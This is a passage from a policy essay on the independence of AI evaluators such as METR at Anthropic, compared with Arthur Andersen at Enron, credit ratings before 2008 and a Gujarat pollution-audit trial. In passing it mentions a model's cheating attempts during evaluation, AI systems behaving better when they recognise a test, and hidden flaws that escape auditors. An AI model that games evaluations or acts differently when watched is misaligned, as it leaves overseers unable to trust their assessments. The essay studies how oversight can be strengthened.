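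A third measure comes from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models and assuming that code quality had not changed, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, models would not necessarily improve twice as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

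Readers can't settle much of this themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The second reason is serious, but both favour secrecy, and an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the redactions. The redactions in the 2025 review had been small because METR could explain why Opus 4 was safe without revealing much about how Anthropic did its research. That is harder when the research process itself is the risk, because the best evidence about the danger is also the information a competitor would most want.

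The finding was not a very hard test of METR's independence, either. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like a company whose progress has doubled. A finding that Anthropic's monitoring didn't work would have been harder for the company to allow.

### What an evaluator can do with a finding

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, object publicly to a redaction and explain which findings depend on evidence that nobody else can see. Apollo will have most of the same powers at OpenAI. But the announced terms don't let any of these evaluators stop a training run or block a model's release, and neither company needs their consent to supervise a model less closely. A favourable report doesn't count as an approval either, so when METR agreed in 2025 that the risk from Opus 4 was low, this didn't give Anthropic any more freedom to use the model.

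After the November report, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full findings.

Before the work began, an approving authority would have had to specify which ratio counted, over which period and for which kinds of task, and what Anthropic could no longer do if the result was above 2. Under the present terms, METR can choose a definition and publish a number, and Anthropic can choose a different definition when it decides whether its own rules apply.

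## Arthur Andersen, Enron and the reform of auditing

The auditors of company accounts have more authority than METR does at Anthropic. US securities law requires listed companies to have an outside auditor examine their financial statements (Congressional Research Service, 2002), so an auditor can seriously harm a company by refusing to approve them. For most of the twentieth century, the main assurance that auditors would use this power honestly was their reputation. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite having one of the best reputations among auditors.

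### What Andersen signed

Enron, an energy company in Houston, was the seventh-largest US corporation by revenue in 2000, according to *Fortune*'s list. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with the company. An inquiry led by William Powers, a member of Enron's board, found that the partnerships let Enron hide huge losses and debts. Democracy Now! reported that they also earned Fastow at least $30 million that shareholders never heard about.

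The accounting rules of the time let a company leave an entity off its balance sheet if outsiders controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital. With $3 million of outside money, Enron could keep an entity worth $100 million and its debts out of Enron's accounts. Other entities, known as the Raptors, promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. But they relied largely on Enron's own shares to pay, so the promise lost its value when the shares and the investments fell together.

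Andersen knew that Enron's accounting was risky, but an in-house expert who objected could not stop the firm from approving it. Exhibits published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations include lists of "high priority" reporting risks that Andersen presented to Enron's audit committee in May 1999 and May 2000. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to how Enron accounted for several deals. The team serving Enron overruled him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained.

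Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), Andersen also earned $5.7 million for work connected with the partnerships, so it was auditing arrangements it had helped to set up. The Powers inquiry concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. Andersen dismissed the inquiry as "nothing more than a self-review" by Enron's board, which was a reasonable criticism of the board's independence, although Andersen was hardly more independent itself.

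The law professor John Coffee told Multinational Monitor (2002) that Andersen withdrew its approval only about a month before Enron failed. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

Andersen's staff destroyed thousands of documents and emails after learning that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating Enron, as Democracy Now!'s *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power* recounts. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had lost its clients and 28,000 jobs.

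### Why reputation failed

*Understanding Enron* (Coffee, 2002) examines gatekeepers, such as auditors, who pledge their reputation to vouch for what a company says. In theory, a gatekeeper with many clients should not risk its reputation for one of them, so Arthur Andersen should not have risked its own for Enron.

The sums seem to support this. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2001. Let *F* be the income a firm keeps by approving bad accounts, *R* the income it loses if the truth comes out, and *q* the chance of that. Approval pays only when

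*F* > *q* × *R*

If *F* is Enron's $52 million and *R* is Andersen's whole revenue, *q* would have to be below about 0.6%, or one chance in 180. Few people would have put the risk of exposure that low for a client like Enron.

But a partner made the decision, and a partner's incentives were very different from the firm's. Coffee's first explanation is that the firm had thousands of clients, while the partner in charge of Enron had, in effect, only one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the partner earns $1 million a year and would lose $700,000 of it if Enron left. Refusing to sign costs the partner $700,000 for certain, while signing costs $1 million only if the truth comes out. The partner therefore expects to lose less by signing unless exposure is more than 70% likely.

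His second explanation is consulting. A company that dismisses its auditor must disclose it, and investors may ask why, but it can buy less consulting from its auditor without telling anyone. This gave Enron a quiet way to punish unwelcome advice. AI companies' control over evaluators' access gives them much the same leverage.

Coffee also thought that auditors had less to fear from the courts. In the 1990s, the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits against firms that merely aided a securities fraud, and Congress made other suits harder to bring and limited what each defendant might have to pay. He also considered the possibility that investors in a booming market hardly cared about auditors' warnings, which would have made a good reputation worth less.

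Rick Antle, a Yale accounting professor, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that auditors lose the client if they refuse too often and may go to jail if they always agree. He added that nobody yet knew enough to say whether the fees had swayed Andersen. That caution still seems right about any single decision, since Andersen's partners may have persuaded themselves that the accounting was acceptable.

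### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Congress had long known about the problem. In the 1970s, after the railway company Penn Central went bankrupt, the Metcalf Report recommended an independent body to set standards and review audits, according to PCAOB's *In the Arena*. Instead, audit firms mostly reviewed one another for the next 25 years. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron collapsed.

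The Act first restricted the consulting that auditors do for their clients. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. The auditor may still sell tax advice and some other services if the client's audit committee agrees in advance.

The Act also requires an audit's lead partner and reviewing partner to be replaced after five years. This limits how long one person's career can depend on one client. However, the firm can keep the client indefinitely, so the same fee is at stake when the new partner takes over.

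Next, Congress took the choice of auditor away from the managers whose figures the auditor checks. A committee of independent directors now hires and oversees the auditor and sets its fee, though the audited company still pays it. Managers still have some influence. More than 250 committee chairs gave interviews in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal talks with management still matter when the chairs judge an auditor.

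Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Its money comes mainly from a fee on listed companies and brokers. Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) puts the fee at $306 million for 2026. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes a report on each inspection, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

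### Did the reforms work?

Academic studies of the inspections are fairly encouraging. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom could not be inspected because governments kept the inspectors out. Auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than those who could not. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, presumably because they trusted the figures more. Neither result shows how often an inspected auditor still approves false accounts.

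The PCAOB's best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
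| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four (the "Big Four") together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these rates don't represent the average audit. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. Part of the improvement reverses an earlier rise, since the Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

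In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts the Big Four's latest drop, from 20% to 8%. Continuing the earlier trend would have brought them to between 14% and 17%, and he puts the odds of luck alone producing the fall at one in 14,000. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but offered none for this one. Its reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May, and its report on EY, whose rate fell furthest, is dated 22 July. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or perhaps the SEC, to remove findings. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether the two recused themselves.

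Kramer admits that this is speculation about a process that is secret by law. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer's calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but neither it nor any public information shows whether the auditors got better or the inspectors became more lenient.

The rate can also fall if auditors know which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. They rechecked the work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over staff cheating in training exams. An AI model that recognises a test can similarly behave better during it.

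Inspection and independence rules do not prevent every audit failure. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian banks probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade, and for several of those years it relied on documents from a trustee and did not make the very simple check of asking the bank directly. The PCAOB had no authority over the audit, but Germany had its own audit regulator by then. In 2023, that regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed clients in Germany. Brundage and colleagues see Wirecard, like Enron, as a case of auditors depending too heavily on large clients.

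### The PCAOB since 2025

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed the provision, but the SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025. Its disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB had completed most of those 37 cases before Williams left.

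The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and its chair's pay by 52%. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In June 2026, the board proposed dropping the requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

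None of this proves that inspections have become lax. The PCAOB still has a large budget for a regulator of its size, and its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, promises to get "back to the basics" of rigorous audits. The SEC defends the cuts as relief for the companies that pay the fee. But the 2002 reforms gave the PCAOB much more protection from the audit firms than from the government, which appoints its members.

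### An auditor of AI auditors

AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants a similar body for AI but does not intend to become the industry's auditor itself. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as an unusually action-oriented think tank. According to The Decoder, it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a nonprofit would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them and check their work. It could fine them or revoke their accreditation. Governments would have the final say on the standards. The nonprofit could pay higher salaries than governments do, which would help it hire people who understand the models. To prevent capture, it would have several sources of funding, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and the audit industries. Several governments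 would have the power to appoint and remove board members.

The PCAOB's last two years are a good argument for involving several governments. But the US government seems unlikely at present to let foreign governments help choose the people who supervise auditors of American AI companies.

A deeper difficulty is that AI has few equivalents of the records and standards for sufficient evidence that inspectors of financial audits rely on. A PCAOB inspector can see from the audit file whether the auditor confirmed the client's cash with the bank, and the bank still has its records. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluators often leave the criteria for passing a test unstated, and that a slightly different model version, or even the timing of the queries, can change the result. An inspector could verify that METR had followed its usual method with GPT-5.6 Sol, but would have no agreed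 standard for deciding whether METR should have counted the cheating attempts as failures or discarded them. The model may also be gone by the time anyone checks, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. Accounting rules were settled enough for Enron to design entities to get around them, and Wirecard's auditor failed to check a record that it could have verified by sending a letter. PCAOB inspectors also mainly judge whether the auditor had enough evidence, and an AI inspector could often do that too. In the game with planted saboteurs, an inspector who read the file could find what the AI auditor's summary had left out, even without knowing which models were saboteurs. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would at least show how much the result depends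 on the auditor.

Inspectors of AI auditors would have too few audits to learn much from the deficiency rate. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits from each of the Big Four in 2025, while an auditor of AI systems might complete five in a year. If an inspector found no deficiency in any of the five, the 95% upper bound on the auditor's deficiency rate would still be 45%. The inspector would therefore have to examine every audit in depth.

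Events also expose financial auditors' mistakes, because a company can't pay its bills with false profits. *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of a later book by Coffee, recounts that hundreds of companies had to restate their accounts in the years around Enron. An AI system with a hidden flaw, however, may work well for years under reduced oversight, so a careless approval can look exactly like a sound one. Umesh reports that, as part of its new strategy, the PCAOB will aim its enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That approach is a poor model for AI, because an oversight body that waited for damage would miss every reckless approval that had not yet caused any.

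The heaviest penalty, barring an auditor from the market, may also be hard to use. Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest audit firms to four, and regulators have since had reason to avoid destroying another. Only a handful of organisations can now audit a frontier AI company in any depth. If an oversight body revoked the accreditation of one, AI companies would have even fewer auditors to choose from, and the remaining auditors would know how much the regulator needed them.

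## Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Arthur Andersen lost its business within a year of Enron's collapse. The three big credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, are still in business, even though they gave their highest ratings to thousands of securities that went bad. At the end of 2025, they accounted for about 93% of outstanding ratings from agencies registered with the SEC.

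A credit rating is an opinion, given as a grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The top grade is triple-A, and BBB is the lowest that counts as "investment grade". Triple-A is normally rare. Angelides (2010), who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, noted that only four American corporations had a triple-A rating from Moody's at the time. Moody's gave that rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006 alone, more than 30 every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them.

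### How BBB bonds became triple-A

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a claim on the payments from a large pool of home loans. A bank buys the loans and sells the claims in slices called tranches. Payments go to the top tranche first, then to the next, so losses reach the bottom tranche first. If the lower tranches make up 20% of the pool, the pool can lose 20% of its value before the top tranche loses anything. This protection is why bonds backed by loans to people with poor credit could have a triple-A rating.

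The lower tranches, often rated BBB, were harder to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* describes how banks solved this by pooling such tranches from many mortgage securities and dividing the pool into new tranches, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Most of a typical CDO was rated triple-A, although it consisted largely of tranches that had not been rated triple-A themselves. One banker told a conference that nobody had wanted the BBB tranches, "so we created the investor". The CDOs' own lower tranches often went into yet more CDOs.

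The agencies justified the higher grade by citing diversification. They assumed that if one BBB tranche failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

Take ten BBB bonds of $10 million each, and suppose that each has a 5% chance of failing and pays nothing if it does. A CDO promises the first $70 million of repayments to its top tranche, which therefore loses money only if at least four bonds fail. If the bonds fail independently, the chance of that is

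P(4 or more fail) = 1 − Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.1%

or about one in 970. The top tranche is nearly fifty times less likely to lose money than any of the bonds inside it.

Now suppose the bonds depend on house prices. Nine times out of ten, prices hold up and each bond has a 1% chance of failing. One time in ten, prices fall across the country and each bond's chance of failing rises to 41%. Each bond's overall chance of failing is still 5% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%).

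| How the bonds fail | Chance that a given bond fails | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 0.1% |
| Mostly in a nationwide slump | 5% | 6.4% |
| All together or not at all | 5% | 5% |

With the slump, the CDO's top tranche is about sixty times as likely to lose money as it would be if the bonds defaulted independently, and slightly more likely than a single BBB bond. An agency could have rated all ten bonds correctly and still underestimated the tranche's risk by a factor of about sixty, because it assumed independence.

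### Too few slumps to learn from

The agencies had records of many mortgages, but for estimating the chance of a nationwide slump, each slump is only one observation, however many mortgages it affects. By the 3/*n* rule, thirty years without one would show only that the yearly chance was below about 10%. Lenders were also relaxing their standards, so even the figures for individual borrowers came partly from a different kind of loan than the ones being rated.

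*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that in 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured securities, which include mortgage securities and CDOs. Nearly a third of these tranches had been rated triple-A.

Downgraded securities don't necessarily lose money, and losses on mortgage securities and CDOs differed widely. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that triple-A mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) projected that CDOs would lose about $420 billion of the $641 billion issued, counting all tranches. This fits the arithmetic above, since the first round of slicing left the top tranche with a real cushion, while the second relied much more heavily on the assumption that the pieces would fail separately.

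There is a fairly good argument that much of this was honest error. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which arranged many of the CDOs, kept large amounts of the top tranches and had some of the largest losses. A bank that knew the ratings were wrong would hardly have kept them. But the bankers who arranged the deals earned bonuses on the volume they sold, so, like the Andersen partner with one client, they could profit from a decision that ruined their employer.

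### The seller chose the rater

The banks that issued the securities chose the rating agencies and paid them. According to figures published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products. Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, said that a bank that disagreed with an agency could "either tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor" (quoted in slides by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008).

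Bad models and a wish to please clients both produce ratings that are too high, so the downgrades alone can't show which was responsible. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) separates the two by comparing two departments of the same agency. One rated new CDOs, which brought in the business, and the other monitored CDOs after the sale. The department rating new deals used more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded later. If that department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one triple-A tranche that failed the agency's key test. Neither changes in the CDOs' contents nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the difference. Shared ignorance about housing can't explain it either, because both departments worked for the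 same agency.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the share of each of 916 CDOs that was rated triple-A with the share that the agency's own model supported. The agency frequently rated a larger share triple-A than its model supported, and increasingly so over time. The excess was largest where the model supported the smallest share, as if analysts were working towards a size that the bank expected.

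CDOs with large adjustments to the model's result later suffered worse downgrades than the others. If analysts had good reasons to overrule the model, those CDOs should have done about as well as the rest. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of triple-A CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down. The study can't show what the analysts were thinking, but its findings make good-faith judgement a poor explanation for the pattern as a whole.

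### Inflated ratings from honest raters

Credit ratings can be too high even if no agency deliberately inflates them. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) presents a model in which each agency's estimate is right on average, but the issuer can look at several and publish only the highest.

A simplified version shows the logic. A bond will lose 4% of its value on average. Each rater's estimate of that loss is equally likely to be *e* percentage points too high or *e* points too low. The issuer collects *n* independent estimates and publishes the lowest. All of them come out too high only with probability (½)ⁿ, and otherwise the issuer has a flattering one to show. On average, the published estimate is too low by

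bias = *e* × (1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ)

The bias is zero with one rater. If two raters might each be wrong by 0.1 points on a simple bond, the bias is 0.05 points, which is hardly worth shopping for. If they might each be wrong by 2 points on a complex CDO, the bias is 1 point, so buyers see an expected loss of 3% instead of 4%. Adding a third rater increases competition but raises the bias to 1.5 points, even though every rater is still honest.

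Skreta and Veldkamp argue that issuers had little incentive to shop for ratings until securities became complex enough for raters to disagree about them. This would explain why ratings had shown no sign of general inflation before then, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s.

Buyers could correct for the bias if they knew how many ratings the issuer had collected and how much raters tended to disagree, but they usually knew neither. Having investors commission the ratings would remove the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could destroy the market for ratings. An investor who pays for a rating can't easily stop others from inferring it from the security's price, so each would rather wait for somebody else to pay.

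*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models raters that can lie. A rater learns privately whether a security is good or bad, and may call a bad one good. It earns the fee now but loses future business if the security fails, the same trade-off Andersen faced between a client's fees and its own reputation. Inflating ratings is profitable only if enough investors take them at face value. In a boom, more investors do so and fewer securities fail and expose inflated ratings, so raters inflate most while the danger is building up. Competition can again do harm because an issuer can seek a better rating from a second rater, so a market with one rater may work better than a market with two.

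The right reform depends on which account is correct. If the problem is honest raters' mistakes, making issuers publish every rating they obtain would fix it. If raters are bending their judgement to win business, publishing more ratings won't help much, and raters' pay has to stop depending on the ratings they give.

Economists have tried to tell shopping from catering by looking at CDOs that carried only one rating. If banks were shopping for ratings, these CDOs should do worse than those with two, because the missing rating was probably unfavourable. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rater were more likely to be downgraded. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that triple-A CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. They also found that an agency tended to adjust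 its result upwards when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. The later study had a longer record and looked at defaults as well as downgrades, so it seems somewhat more likely that the agencies were relaxing their standards to match each other than that banks were merely withholding honest but unfavourable ratings.

Regulators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this on corporate bonds and their issuers, using Fitch's uneven growth across industries in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch's share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, became less closely correlated with the yields that investors demanded, and predicted default less well. The last two results matter because higher ratings alone might have meant that companies had become safer.

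The finding is contested, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were high for some other reason. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for such differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. So competition doesn't reliably inflate the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, where the shopping model would predict little effect anyway. The evidence that agencies gave way to commercial pressure is much stronger for CDOs.

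### Ratings with legal force

Ratings also sold because investors needed them to satisfy regulations, whether or not they believed them. Under a 2001 US rule, a bank needed $8 of capital to hold $100 of a BBB tranche, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of a triple-A one. On a $1 billion holding, the triple-A rating reduced the capital required by $64 million. If capital cost the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, this saved it $3.2 million a year. Other rules and many funds' own bylaws limited investors to highly rated securities. The law professor Frank Partnoy had argued since the 1990s that agencies were selling "regulatory licences".

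A licence weakens the usual check on bad information, which is that buyers stop paying for it. Griffin and Tang's comparison of the two departments hints at this, since investors did not demand higher yields from CDOs that the agency had rated on more lenient assumptions. Yields can't show whether investors trusted the agency completely or wanted the grade regardless of how the agency reached it.

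The professionals closer to the deals did not make up for this either. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, told the Commission that judging the agencies' assumptions "was not what we brought to the table". Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, said that the stability of the ratings had lulled him. Both were experts on CDOs, but they left it to others to judge whether the ratings were sound.

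Because ratings had legal force, downgrades were also more disruptive. When a security lost its triple-A rating, its owners might have to raise more capital or sell while many others were doing the same. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies, and that their downgrades in 2007 and 2008 "wreaked havoc across markets and firms".

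Andersen disappeared even though audits were compulsory, so the licence alone does not explain why the rating agencies survived. Andersen's clients could get the audit they needed from four large rivals that Enron had not discredited. The rating agencies had failed together, so an issuer that needed a rating had no big agency with an intact reputation to turn to. The agencies were also hard to sue because courts often treated ratings as opinions.

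### The reforms after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. Bank regulators switched to formulas and other tests in their capital rules. This was the most direct attempt to remove the rating agencies' regulatory licence, but it applied only to federal rules. State insurance regulators, foreign governments and private investment contracts continued to use ratings, and small investors still have few other ways to judge a bond. The three rating agencies have kept about 93% of the market, which suggests that federal law was only part of the reason customers used them.

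The Act did much less about who pays for ratings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that it had left the conflict of interest in the agencies' business model largely alone. The Senate's version of the bill, through an amendment by Senator Al Franken, would have created a board to assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The issuer would still have paid for the rating but could no longer have chosen the agency. The final law directed the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it never set up the board.

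Central assignment would have stopped banks from shopping for the first rating, so raters would not have needed to please a particular bank. But a rater that gets its share of the work regardless has little reason to do it well, unless the board favours raters with better records. Central assignment also does not correct errors that all raters share. Warren Buffett, whose company was a large shareholder in Moody's, doubted that the change would have prevented the bad mortgage ratings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warren Buffett defends credit rating firms*. He had an obvious interest, but he was probably right about shared errors, since picking at random among three agencies that all underestimate the chance of a slump still produces a bad rating.

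A Senate panel suggested in 2011 that the SEC rank the credit rating agencies by accuracy. Accuracy is hard to compare in good years because triple-A securities almost never fail then, so a careless agency can have the same record as a careful one until a slump.

### Certificates for AI agents

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. But some evaluators have admitted to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that they worry about losing access, and pooled money alone wouldn't remove that worry.

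The comparison becomes closer if a certificate gains legal force. Suppose a law required an engineer to approve a coding agent's changes unless the agent held an autonomy certificate of the kind that Feng and colleagues propose. Every company using the agent would then have a reason to want the certificate even if it was wrong, because it would let the company avoid paying for the engineer's review, which cost $200,000 a year in the earlier example. The developer would have a reason to find an issuer willing to grant the certificate.

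AI developers could also benefit from shopping for assessments, because honest evaluators can disagree widely, for instance over how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. A developer could commission three assessments under non-disclosure agreements and submit only the most flattering. Requiring it to register each assessment before the work began, and to give all the results to the approving body, would remove much of that advantage.

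AI certifiers could also misjudge correlation, much as the rating agencies did. Suppose 1,000 companies run the same certified agent, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, there will be about ten a year, and the certifier will soon learn whether its estimate was right. If they all come from one hidden flaw that shows up once a century on average, the certifier has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in the first decade, but sooner or later all 1,000 will fail in the same year. A regulator might then hesitate to withdraw the certificate, because all 1,000 companies would need their reviewers back at once.

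In some respects, AI certifiers would be in a worse position than the rating agencies were. Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings with bond prices, but an AI agent's trustworthiness has no market price. An AI system may also behave differently when it is being examined, which a mortgage does not. However, researchers can test AI auditors by planting flaws in models and counting how many each auditor finds, whereas nobody could stage a housing slump to test the rating agencies. A board that assigned auditors to developers could use these scores to send more work to the better auditors, without waiting for a disaster to rank them. At present, though, there are too few qualified auditors for such a board to choose between.

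The main financial reform, stripping credit ratings of legal force and leaving banks to judge bonds by other means, wouldn't work for AI certification. If an approving authority had no legal force, each AI company would decide for itself when to supervise its systems less, as it does now. A law could still limit how much depends on any one certificate, for example by capping how many companies may rely on the same model before someone has checked what would happen if it failed everywhere at once.

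## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

Enron chose Arthur Andersen, and banks chose the agencies that rated their CDOs. Both cases suggest that auditors go easy on clients who choose and pay them, but neither shows whether the result would have changed if someone else had paid. Economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this in a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

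### The old system

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit scheme in 1996 because inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant in the sample had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme was strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. It could also close a plant that filed no report and cut off its water and electricity.

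Audit prices suggested that much of the auditing was a formality. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants outside the new system paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, and lost.

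### What the experiment changed

The researchers took every eligible plant in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, put 233 into a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
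- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

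Checking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If each visit independently had a one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked.

### What the auditors and plants did

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat readings showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

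| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
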